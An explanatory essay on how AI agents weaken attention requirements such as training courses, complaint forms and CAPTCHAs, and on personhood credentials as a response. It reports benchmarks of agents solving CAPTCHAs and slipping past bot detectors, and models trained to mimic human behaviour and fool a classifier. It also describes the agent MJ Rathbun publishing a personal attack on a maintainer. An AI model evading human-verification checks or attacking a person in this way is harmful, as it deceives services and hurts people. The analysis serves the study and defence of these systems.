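# AI agents, requirements for human attention, and proof of personhood

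## What requirements for human attention are meant to do

Many institutions ask people to spend time or effort, and treat it as evidence of something they cannot observe directly. In mandatory workplace training, for example, an employee opens a course on bribery or harassment, sits through the material and answers a quiz, and the company's system marks the course "completed". In July 2025 OpenAI added an "agent mode" to its chatbot ChatGPT. Radical Compliance's *More on AI Agents Taking Employee Training* describes how an employee can give the agent the web address of the course and tell it to take the course. The agent goes through the material and submits answers in the employee's name, and the system still marks the course "completed".

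An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in steps, for example by operating a web browser. Employees avoided doing their own training long before such software existed. Ethena's *Is your mandatory training so bad*, from a company that sells compliance courses and tested an agent on some of them, describes executives who had an assistant do their training and engineers who wrote scripts to click through it. An assistant has to be paid and a script takes skill to write, but an agent needs only a couple of typed sentences. In HR Brew's *Are AI agents taking your employee compliance trainings?*, Ethena's head of marketing thought it unlikely that many employees were using agents this way yet.

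The course is an attention requirement, meaning a rule or system that uses a person's time or effort as evidence of something else, such as understanding, sincerity or being human.

### Four things a requirement can show

A requirement for human attention may be meant to show that a human is present, that this human has not been counted before, that the person is attending or has understood, or that a known person will be accountable for what follows. None of these implies the others. A student can be present but asleep, a careful reader can vote twice from two accounts, and an official can become accountable for a decision by signing it without having read it.

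A CAPTCHA is an automatic test meant to show that a human is present by setting a task that people should find easy and software hard. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, traces the technique to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista put distorted text on the page where anyone could submit a web address for indexing. Rijo calls the premise economic because the task takes a human little effort and software a lot, which puts a heavy burden on anyone who registers accounts at machine speed. Software now passes many of these tests. Even before it could, one person could pass repeatedly, so a CAPTCHA never showed that the visitor was new.

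A training module is meant mainly to make employees understand a rule, and also to hold them accountable for following it. An employee with a completed course on file cannot easily claim not to have known the rule. Ethena points out that many companies must provide training under legal settlements, regulations or statutes, and that doubt about who really took a course could weaken a later disciplinary case. When the agent in the opening case completes the course, the file still has the employee's name on it, but the employee has not gained the understanding it is supposed to certify.

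An attendance check should show that a particular enrolled person is in the room. The enrolment list shows whether anyone appears twice. Schools and licensing bodies often also treat presence as a stand-in for attention, which is a much weaker inference.

In public comment, the purpose of requiring human attention depends on how the agency uses the letters. If it counts them to measure opinion, each letter has to come from a different human, and the effort of writing is a sign that the writer cares. If it reads them for facts and arguments, a good argument is just as useful from an author who has written before.

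A human approval step requires a person to agree before an automated decision takes effect. It should show attention and accountability, meaning that somebody examined the recommendation and will answer for it. A click on "approve" attaches a person's name to the decision, but it is poor evidence that the person examined the recommendation.

### Why effort carries information

Economists have a precise account of when an observer can learn something from a person's effort. An employer cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when something the applicant chooses to do, such as getting an education, can reveal this. He found that a signal separates good applicants from poor ones only if it costs the good ones less, where costs include time.

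Spence's example has two groups of workers. Those in group I are worth 1 to the employer, and *y* units of education cost them *y*. Those in group II are worth 2, and the same education costs them only *y*/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. Group I doesn't get the education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. Group II gets it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education doesn't make workers more productive in this model.

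If a machine produces the signal and halves everyone's costs, the employer can double the threshold and separate the two groups as before. But if both groups can buy the signal at the same price *k* per unit, no threshold *y*\*, however high, separates them, because group I stays out only when *ky*\* is above 1 and group II takes part only when *ky*\* is below 1. An agent that writes equally well for everyone, at the same few cents, comes close to this case.

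On Freelancer.com, employers hire freelancers for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely written proposals for coding work on the site matched the job on offer. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, tailoring improved a worker's chances much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. The paper also simulated a market with no written signal. In that market, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

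Those two percentages come from a model, but *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what happened after the same site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52%, but the study found no change in overall hiring or wages. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site and are harder to fake. That may favour established workers over newcomers.

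Requiring effort can also ration something scarce. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) calls a burden that a person must bear to qualify for a benefit an "ordeal". Nobody receives what the claimant gives up, so the ordeal is wasteful in itself, but it can screen out people who would gain little from the benefit. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of welfare and another only 10, and the office cannot tell them apart. An ordeal that reduces each applicant's welfare by 11 units keeps the second away and leaves the first with a net gain of 89. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care.

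Nichols and Zeckhauser set a condition much like Spence's, that the ordeal must burden impostors substantially more than the people the benefit is meant for. Forms often fail this condition. A long form in official English may be too hard for a disabled or foreign-born applicant with a strong claim, but only a small nuisance to a healthy native speaker with a weak one.

### One party posing as many

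Systems that count people have also used effort for another purpose. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur, describes what happens when one party poses as many in such a system. This is now called a Sybil attack. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, which may keep copies of a file on several computers so that no single bad one can destroy it. The copies don't protect the file if those computers are really one computer under several names.

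Douceur proved that a network can do little to stop one party from posing as many without a trusted authority to certify identities. If the network makes each newcomer spend some resource, such as computing power, a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present ρ identities. Unless the network tests everyone simultaneously, the attacker can exceed even that number by passing under one name, freeing the resource and passing again under the next. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, since a large enough group of false members can vouch for as many more as it likes. Resource tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and the whole system checks them at once, and Douceur thought no large network could meet those conditions.

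Human attention was distributed more equally than most resources are. Nobody has more than 24 hours in a day, and anyone who wanted to be heard a thousand times had to write a thousand letters or pay other people to write them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) similarly observes that attackers' reliance on human labour limited the scale and quality of online deception. Once agents do the writing, the limiting resource is money, which people have in very unequal amounts. A budget of $1,000 pays for 100 submissions if each takes $10 of somebody's time, but 5,000 if an agent produces each one for $0.20.

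### A complaint form

In a made-up example, this time without impostors, a public office accepts complaints through a form that takes most people time worth $10 to them. There are 1,000 people with strong claims, worth $100 each. For 200 of them, disability or language raises the burden of the form to $120, so they do not file, while the other 800 do. Another 9,000 people have claims worth only $5, so they do not file either. Then an agent becomes available that will fill in the form for $0.20.

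| | People fill in the form | An agent files for $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claims filed | 800 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Small claims filed | 0 of 9,000 | 9,000 of 9,000 |
| Reading time, at ten minutes a complaint | about 133 hours | about 1,667 hours |
| Reading time per strong claim | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |

The old form was an ordeal that mostly worked. It kept out every small claim and let through four in five strong claims, and it took up $8,000 worth of claimants' time. The strong claims it kept out all belonged to the 200 people who found the form hardest. When an agent fills in the form, those 200 people claim, but so do 9,000 people with small claims.

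Whether the office hears the 200 people it used to miss depends on how much staff time it has. If it still has only 133 hours, it can read 800 of the 10,000 complaints. If it picks them at random, about 80 will be strong claims, including about 16 from the 200. Everyone with a strong claim can now file, but the office deals with a tenth as many strong claims as before. Reading all the complaints would take more than 1,500 extra hours, or nearly eight for each of the 200. However, the 9,000 people with small claims are not cheating, and a regulator might well want to know that they have each lost $5, or $45,000 in total.

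The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) runs a complaint portal with a similar problem. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024, and 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). Credit reporting drew roughly 150,000 complaints in 2019, according to Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026). The CFPB blames credit repair firms, influencers who urge followers to file, and AI-driven tools that dispute accurate entries. Its totals do not show how much each contributed. AI agents cannot explain all of the rise since 2019, because complaints had already reached 3.2 million in 2024, the year before ChatGPT had an agent mode.

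The Bureau responded by making filing harder. New accounts must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. Complainants must also attest that the complaint is true and give personal details that identify them as a real person, as American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports. On the portal, the Bureau tells people to take errors to the credit bureaus first. A director at the National Consumer Law Center (2026) called this an apparent "effort to stifle complaints". An expert in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* warned that the changes could affect vulnerable people who already face barriers. These people are the 200 in the example, and a new hurdle may shut them out again.

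*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes the same double effect in courts, newspapers, hiring and science, which all relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. Rich people could always hire someone to write for them, and Schneier and Sanders welcome tools that give everyone else the same help. They object when a lobbyist uses those tools to pass off one opinion as thousands. An office that receives only the text may be unable to tell these uses apart.

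There are five competing responses. The first is to build better tests, using tasks or traces of behaviour on which people and software still differ. The second is personhood credentials, which Adler and colleagues propose. An issuer would check each applicant and grant them at most one credential, which would show a website that its holder is a person and reveal nothing else about them. The third is to cap or charge for use, whether the user is human or not. The fourth is to require the desired result instead of time spent, as when an employer lets staff who already know the material pass a quiz and skip the course. The fifth is to reject personhood checks and put up with more automated traffic. Supporters of this response argue that the checks would exclude people and endanger anonymous speech.

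## Whether tests can still tell people from software

Companies that make tests argue that a test is useful as long as it makes large-scale abuse too expensive, even if software sometimes passes it. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs to websites, said in a February statement that CAPTCHAs raise an attacker's costs and slow an attack down, which reduces the total number of attacks. The company uses many kinds of puzzle at once and changes or drops a puzzle when software starts to solve it more often.

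A test can deter spam even if software sometimes passes it, because failed attempts add to the cost of each account. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a pass costs *c*/*p* on average. Suppose a spammer earns 5 cents from each new account and spends 2 cents on each attempt. With software that passes 90% of the time, an account costs about 2.2 cents and the spammer makes a profit. With software that passes 20% of the time, an account costs 10 cents and the spammer loses money.

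Raising the cost of passing a test deters only people who need many passes and gain little from each. An employee who wants an agent to take a compliance course needs one pass and would pay 10 cents for it. A test that only raises costs therefore protects a sign-up page much better than a training course.

hCaptcha says that it regularly sees total attack volume fall by 70–90% on sites that install its enterprise product, even where they already had other defences. That fits the argument, but it is the seller's own figure, and the statement does not give the number of sites. Some of the attackers may simply have moved to other sites. A fall in attacks also reveals nothing about how many people fail the puzzles.

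Test makers also argue that the way software does a task may distinguish it from a person, even when its answer is right. hCaptcha concedes that AI models now match people on many benchmarks, but it expects differences between human and machine perception to remain useful for detecting software for years.

### Puzzles, background scores and traces of behaviour

The most familiar kind of test is a puzzle. The visitor picks out the traffic lights in a grid of pictures, or drags a piece into a gap, and the service checks the answer. Most of hCaptcha's visible tests are puzzles. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 shows a box marked "I'm not a robot", then a grid of pictures if ticking the box leaves doubt about whether the visitor is human.

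Background scoring checks visitors without a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, based on the browser and the visitor's behaviour, with a default cut-off of 0.5. Website owners choose what to do with a low score, such as blocking the visitor or asking for further proof. Turnstile, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, mainly checks the browser itself. Website owners like these products because puzzles drive customers away.

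The newest kind of test gives the visitor a task, as a puzzle does, but analyses how the visitor solves it. It records the order of the clicks, the pauses and the mistakes, and compares them with how people usually do the task, so a visitor can fail even with a correct answer.

Background scoring is now the most common of the three. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, looked for four major testing products on 350,174 home pages of popular websites and found at least one on 35,786. Of these, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, 25% reCAPTCHA v2, 5% Turnstile and 3% hCaptcha. The true number is higher, because many sites put a test only on the sign-up or payment page. Most of the sites they found do not rely on a puzzle, so research on whether software can solve puzzles applies to only a minority of them.

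Many other sites barely test their visitors. The security company DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% let in all ten, according to Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. DataDome sells protection against such visitors, so it benefits from reporting a high number. Some of those sites may also have nothing worth protecting.

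### How the early puzzles fell

AltaVista used distorted text in 1997 as a practical fix. According to a history at Rutgers University, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford formalised the idea at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000 and named it CAPTCHA. Their program EZ-Gimpy showed a single distorted word. People see a stretched or half-hidden letter as a whole, which the text-recognition software of the time could not do.

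In their 2003 paper *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn and colleagues proposed building such tests on unsolved problems in artificial intelligence. Either the test keeps software out, or somebody writes a program that passes it and so solves a problem researchers wanted solved. On this view, a CAPTCHA is expected to stop working eventually, so its makers need a supply of new problems that people find easy.

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles and colleagues (2023) measured how well people solved the CAPTCHAs then in use and compared their performance with published results for bots. The bots matched or beat the people. Most of those bots were built for one kind of puzzle, so CAPTCHA makers could hope to stop them by inventing a new kind. That is less likely to work against a general AI model, which can read the instructions for a puzzle it has never seen.

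### Which puzzles still stop AI models

In May 2025, Luo, Li and colleagues published *Open CaptchaWorld*, one of the first tests of general models on interactive puzzles. They made 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as sliding a piece into place or clicking icons in a given order, and agents had to solve them in a real browser. People succeeded 93.3% of the time. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, succeeded 40.0% of the time, and no other agent did better than 25%.

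Luo and colleagues measured this large gap on a selection of puzzles that left out distorted text and simple picture recognition, because ordinary software already solves those. The benchmark therefore shows that in 2025 people could solve some puzzles that agents could not, but it doesn't show how agents would have done on the average website. The sample was also small. Each agent tried each of the 20 puzzle types once, so o3's score would amount to eight puzzles solved. People failed about one puzzle in 15, which is a lot of failures for a busy site.

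In December 2025, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types from the same collection. The models received the pictures and the instruction, and the researchers checked the answers, so the models did not have to operate a browser. They reliably solved puzzles that mostly involve recognising something, such as choosing the right animal, at about the cost and speed of a person. They did badly when they had to place a dot at an exact point, click objects in order or add up dice. Often a model described the right approach but gave the wrong coordinates or count.

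Wang and colleagues used this to repair the animal puzzle. When they changed it to also require an exact position and some counting, the success rate of the best models fell from over 95% to 0%. This is good evidence for hCaptcha's claim that a maker can adapt, though how long a repair lasts is still unknown.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that some repairs do not last long. The benchmark tested eight newer models on ten types of puzzle, and this time the models had to operate the page themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70.0%. Exact positions and ordering had been weak points six months earlier, but Opus aligned a slider correctly 98% of the time and clicked photographs in the right order 97% of the time. The two studies used different puzzles, so their scores are not directly comparable. Opus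 still ordered small icons correctly only 56% of the time.

Makers can also raise a puzzle's difficulty without changing its type. On harder versions of five of the puzzles, Opus fell to 62%, GPT-5.4 to 37% and Gemini to 24%. But Song and colleagues report no results for people on these versions, and a tighter tolerance or more confusing pictures make a puzzle harder for people too. Websites need to know the gap between people's scores and software's, which a low software score alone doesn't show.

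*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, a proposal from February 2026, aims to keep tests easier for people than for software. It describes 27 types of puzzle that people should solve quickly but that require software to handle a changing page step by step. Some use moving images, which take more data to load, so a site has to consider visitors with slow connections.

All these studies used puzzles that the researchers built or collected. *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a 2025 test by Roundtable, which sells bot detection, used the real reCAPTCHA v2 on Google's demonstration page. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. The test had 75 trials, about 25 per model.

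The type of picture grid mattered more than the choice of model. On a fixed grid, Claude solved 47.1% of the individual challenges. When new pictures replaced the ones it clicked, it solved 21.2%, often because it mistook the new pictures for an error. When one object stretched across several squares, it solved none, and neither of the other models got above 2%. The researchers themselves found this last type the easiest of the three.

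GPT-5 scored low largely because it was slow. It spent so long reasoning, and clicked and unclicked the same square so often, that the challenge timed out. A later model that reasons faster could score much higher even if it recognized images no better, so a time limit is a fragile protection.

GPT-6 Astra, a later model than those in these benchmarks, did much better on a different set of puzzles. On September 8, 2026, a developer reported that it had passed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game of varied CAPTCHA-like tasks, and received the game's certificate of humanity, according to Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026). Another strong 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, struggled for a long time with a CAPTCHA in a transcript that Anthropic published. Neither episode gives a success rate.

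### Whether the process gives software away

If software increasingly finds the right answer, a test maker can check how it got there. Song and colleagues did this for eight of their ten types of puzzle, counting a right answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle on the page. Under this stricter rule, the leading models' scores dropped sharply.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer with a valid record of actions |
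|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |

Opus was the best model at finding answers but came third when its actions also had to be valid, so the stricter test measures something besides skill at puzzles. It is less clear whether that test can tell people from software. The researchers wrote the rules for a valid record, and without results for people, nobody knows how many honest visitors would break them. Someone who drags a slider in an unusual way or uses a keyboard instead of a mouse might break them.

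*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with people on 30 short exercises, mostly from cognitive psychology, such as remembering a string of digits or judging whether two shapes are the same after a rotation. Each takes less than a minute. The researchers kept results from 97 people recruited online and collected 50 runs from each of three agents, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

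The agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. The researchers then trained a classifier for each task to estimate whether a run came from a person or an agent. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person's run as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent's. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On those 13 tasks, classifiers given only the scores had an average AUC of 0.55, compared with 0.88 for classifiers given measures of the process, such as which kinds of mistake came early or late in a list.

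On the CAPTCHA tasks, people and agents were equally good at choosing the right pictures, but they moved between the rows and columns of the grid differently.

This is the best evidence for the test makers' second argument, though three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with a commercial interest in the result. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. The agents received one still screenshot at a time, and a separate program turned their replies into clicks. An agent that watches the screen continuously could leave different traces. For that reason, the researchers expect agents to catch up on the tasks with moving images.

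A more serious doubt is whether the difference would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. Rmus and colleagues used a classifier to label sessions on three of the tasks as human or not, and it labelled at most 20% of the standard agents' sessions as human. It labelled 44% as human for Centaur, a model that other scientists had trained on more than ten million human choices in psychology experiments. When Rmus and colleagues trained models to match the measures the classifier used, an average of 66% of sessions passed as human, and 90.5% did for the largest model.

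That success did not carry over well. When the classifier used different measures from the same task, the share that passed fell to 39%, and on a different task it fell to 20%, about the level of the best standard agent. In *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy, three of the researchers behind this work, conclude that the method is robust as long as the AI does not know how it will be evaluated. They add that models are becoming more capable without becoming more humanlike.

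The first conclusion follows from the results, but its condition is hard to meet. A test on a public website has to classify millions of visitors, including hostile ones, and it can't stay secret as a laboratory test can, so its maker has to keep inventing tasks, as puzzle makers do. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically, which would help if each new task still reliably separated people from software.

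The second conclusion is harder to accept because it describes models that nobody had trained to behave like people in these tasks. Training Centaur on human choices more than doubled the share of sessions that passed, without any attempt to match the classifier's measures. Companies have had little reason to train their ordinary agents this way, but a widely used process test would give them one.

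### What background scoring catches

Studies comparing detection products disagree more than studies comparing puzzles. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five products on five everyday tasks, including a sign-up form and a survey. Each product was tested on 150 sessions, split equally among simple scripts, tools that take over a person's browser, and AI agents. The worst product caught 33% of the automated visitors, and the best, Roundtable's own, caught about 87%. reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha came next, and Turnstile was in the bottom two.

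According to the researchers, products that monitor behaviour do better than those that rely mainly on browser and network checks. Those checks can catch a script that uses a fake browser, but an agent in a real browser looks normal. Monitoring behaviour may still detect the agent if it types at an unnaturally even speed.

Tests that watch behaviour can miss agents. ChatGPT's agent, for example, got past reCAPTCHA v3 on the sign-up form. The published rates combine all three types of visitor, so they do not show how well each product did against agents alone.

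The word "bot" covers several kinds of visitor, including scripts and AI agents, and protection against one kind may not work against another. A site that bought a product years ago to block scripts may see that it still blocks them and not notice the agents getting through.

Resemble AI, another seller, reported a still wider gap between its own tool, which caught at least 98.8% of disguised AI agents, and six existing tools, which caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, points out that neither figure comes with a sample size or a measure of how often the tools mistook people for agents. Without those, the figures are weak evidence, especially from a company promoting its own product.

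Judging a product's detection rate requires knowing how often it wrongly flags people and how common agents are. Suppose a product catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. If half of a site's 10,000 visitors are agents, it flags 4,500 agents and 100 people, which many sites would accept. If only 100 of the 10,000 are agents, the same product flags 90 agents and 198 people, so more than two-thirds of the visitors it stops are human. Roundtable acknowledges that its benchmark did not measure errors on people.

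### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as a pass. In the reCAPTCHA v2 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved fewer than half of the challenges of each type, yet succeeded in 60% of trials because an agent that failed one challenge could try another. If attempts are independent, software that passes 40% of the time has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of passing at least once in three tries. Allowing repeated attempts therefore makes a test much weaker than the software's single-attempt pass rate suggests.

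What counts as a catch also varies. Roundtable counted an agent as caught if hCaptcha showed it a puzzle and it didn't solve it. Many agents didn't try because their makers had set them up to leave CAPTCHAs alone, and most of those that tried solved the puzzle easily. Roundtable therefore calls hCaptcha's result an upper bound. Visitors would get through more often if they told their agents to solve the puzzles or used agents without such limits. So part of the protection sites have today depends on AI companies keeping these policies.

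Ousat and colleagues found that an agent's background score depended heavily on the browser it ran in, so two honest tests of the same agent can produce opposite results. Products also change without notice, so a result from one month may not hold the next.

Most published scores understate what the best software can do now because they come from older models. o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 all predate GPT-6 Astra. People are not getting better at CAPTCHAs, so each time a maker raises the difficulty to keep up with software, some people who used to pass will fail.

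The results do agree that a correct answer is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human. Correct answers are weakest as evidence on text and image-recognition tests, where several models now score close to 100%, and somewhat better on puzzles that need precise, ordered actions. The way a visitor works through a task is currently better evidence. But most of the studies that show this used unmodified agents, and the one that trained models to imitate people found this evidence much weaker when the models had the right target.

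A site can still use such evidence to decide whom to slow down. It can ask a person it wrongly suspects for another proof, and letting in a few agents does little harm. But an 88% chance that a person looks more human than an agent is of little use to an institution that must vouch for a particular individual, such as a licensing body that records forty hours of study.

A site that detects an agent still has to decide what to do with it. hCaptcha lets its customers block agents, challenge them or keep them out of some parts of a site, and argues that legitimate agents should identify themselves. In the complaint office described earlier, 200 people with strong claims could not file until an agent could fill in the form for them. A perfect detector would stop those 200 along with everyone else who used an agent, unless the office had another way to learn that a real person was behind each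 complaint.

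## The case for proving personhood with a credential

Personhood credentials, which an issuer would grant at most once to each person, would give the complaint office another way to check that a real person is behind each complaint, without learning who it is. The office could accept two complaints a year per credential, whether a person or an agent filled in the form. The 200 people who need an agent could use one, and nobody could file 5,000 complaints under invented names. The 9,000 people with small claims could still file because they are real, so credentials would not prevent a long queue of real people.

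Adler and colleagues base their case for such credentials on two trends. AI-run accounts are becoming harder to recognise because they write like people, show realistic faces and browse like ordinary visitors. They are also becoming cheaper to run in bulk because prices are falling and anyone can download capable models. Services therefore need a signal that software cannot produce, however capable it becomes.

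They argue that none of the existing signals is good enough. Tests of behaviour become less reliable as AI improves. Fees burden poorer users and don't deter profitable fraud. Tools that detect AI-generated text miss a network of fake accounts that only reposts what real people wrote. A selfie with a driving licence reveals the user's identity when the site only needs proof that the user is a real person, and AI can fake the picture. Phone numbers are too easy to acquire in bulk.

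They also fear that, without a better option, services will demand proof of legal identity everywhere and so tie people's names to everything they do online. Much of the argument depends on comparing a credential with that outcome. A credential is far less intrusive than a passport scan but more intrusive than an open website, so the case is strongest for services that would otherwise ask for identification.

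### Two requirements and three uses

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. First, the issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential and must limit its use by anyone else, for example by making it expire. Second, the holder must have a different, lasting pseudonym at each service, and these pseudonyms must be impossible to link, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

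Existing documents and tokens tend to meet only one of these. Passports are roughly limited to one per person, but a passport's number is the same wherever the holder shows it. Cloudflare and Apple already use a standard called Privacy Pass, whose anonymous tokens let visitors skip CAPTCHAs. According to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), those tokens attest to a solved challenge or a genuine device, but never to a person.

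The credential's most obvious use is against sockpuppets, false accounts that pose as separate people. A forum could allow one verified account per credential and label those accounts. Somebody could still run one misleading verified account, but not enough of them to make an opinion look popular.

Adler and colleagues also propose the credential as a defense against bot attacks, in which automated accounts abuse a service and return under new names after a ban. If a site bans a pseudonym, the person behind it can't use the same credential to get another one there. The same limit would stop one person from claiming a free trial 50 times, but it would also make a mistaken ban much harder to escape.

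The remaining use of credentials is to counter AI agents that mislead others about whose goals they serve. DiResta, one of the paper's co-authors, describes an agent called MJ Rathbun in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. The agent offered code to matplotlib, a charting program, and published a personal attack on the maintainer who rejected it. Its operator was hard to trace. With credentials, the project could require proof that each agent acts for a person, and refuse later agents from anyone whose agent misbehaves. The maintainer still wouldn't learn the operator's name. Adler and colleagues concede that suing an operator requires identifying them, which a credential alone doesn't do.

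They expect this to work even if verification is voluntary, because agents without it will start to look suspicious. By the same reasoning, people who decline a credential would also look suspicious.

### How the credential works

The design relies on a hash function, H, which turns any input into a string that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work out the input from the string.

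1. Ana's phone picks a secret number *s*, too long and random for anyone to guess, and makes a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides *s*, but Ana can't later swap in a different number.
2. The issuer checks that Ana is a person who has not enrolled before. It then signs the commitment without learning *s*.
3. When Ana joins service A, her phone computes the pseudonym H(*s*, A) from the secret and the service's name.
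4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The statement is that the phone knows a number *s* that the issuer has signed, and that this pseudonym is H(*s*, A).
5. The service checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym in its records. If the pseudonym is new, the service stores it and opens an account. If not, it refuses.

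The proof has to cover both halves of the statement, because if the phone proved only that it held a signed number, Ana could make up a new pseudonym for every account. Adler and colleagues outline a close variant in which the issuer keeps a list of public keys and the user proves that they hold the private key to one of them. They compare the pseudonym to a method from digital cash that stops anyone from spending a coin twice.

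Now suppose Ana joins a forum and also sends a comment to a government agency, using the same credential.

| Who | What they see | What the credential hides from them |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Ana's name, her documents and the commitment | Which services she uses |
| Forum | Pseudonym 7f3a, a valid proof and her posts | Her name, and whether she wrote to the agency |
| Agency | Pseudonym c91e, a valid proof and her comment | Her name, and whether she uses the forum |
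| All three together | Everything above | Whose pseudonyms these are, and whether they belong to the same person |

If Ana asks the forum for a second account, her phone computes 7f3a again and the forum refuses. If the forum bans 7f3a, she can still write to the agency as c91e.

The last row of the table is true only of the credential itself. Adler and colleagues point out that sites can often recognise a user by their browser, and Ana might give both sites the same email address. The proof also hides Ana only among the people her issuer has enrolled, so if there are only 12, the forum knows she is one of them.

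A lost phone is a harder problem. If the issuer signs a new secret for Ana, all her pseudonyms change and she loses her accounts. A banned user could also falsely report a lost phone to get a clean start. To cancel the old credential, the issuer may need to store more about her, which weakens her privacy. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials which expire quickly would limit the harm, but they don't claim to have removed the trade-off.

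Porcelli describes personhood credentials as "a concept and a framework without a deployment", although World, a scheme that scans irises, already uses zero-knowledge proofs with a separate identifier for each context. Porcelli considers the version with pseudonyms ideal for the European Union, whose member states must offer residents a digital identity wallet, but finds that nobody can deploy it yet. Porcelli instead proposes a limited supply of anonymous tokens, which a person's browser spends at the sites they visit. A site that accepts a token can tell that a person vouches for the visitor, but it gets no pseudonym, so it can't recognise a banned visitor who comes back.

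### From untraceable money to proof of personhood

The cryptography goes back to the 1980s, when David Chaum worked on payments that a bank could verify but not trace. Chaum's blind signature lets a bank sign a number without seeing it. A toy version uses remainders after division by 33. The bank signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which should give back the original number. To get a signature on 5, a customer disguises it by multiplying by 2³, which gives 40, or a remainder of 7. The bank raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The customer removes the disguise by dividing by 2 and gets 14. Since 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the customer has a valid signature on a number the bank never saw. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

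Chaum applied the same thinking to credentials, so that people could use a different pseudonym with each organisation and still show one organisation proofs from another. These anonymous credentials can certify an age or a subscription just as well as personhood.

The term "proof of personhood" came from blockchains, some of which give influence in proportion to computing power ("proof of work") and others in proportion to money ("proof of stake"). In 2017 Borge and colleagues used it for a scheme that would count people instead. Participants gather at an agreed place and time, with their faces covered if they wish, and each leaves with exactly one cryptographic token. The gathering meets the conditions Douceur thought no large network could meet, because each person has one body and the organisers count everyone at once. But somebody has to organise it, and separate gatherings have to happen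 at the same time.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) separates personhood from identity, which distinguishes people by their attributes or affiliations. Personhood gives every real person the right to take part, whoever they are.

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) aim to give the field a rigorous basis. Following common practice in cryptography, they define security by describing an imaginary, perfectly honest intermediary, then show that a real protocol does the same job without one. They do this for several goals, including pseudonyms that nobody can link across contexts and resistance to Sybil attacks. Their constructions combine two types of credential. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which attest that the holder is unique and may also certify attributes such as age. People issue verifiable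 relationship credentials to one another to record reputation and real-world dealings.

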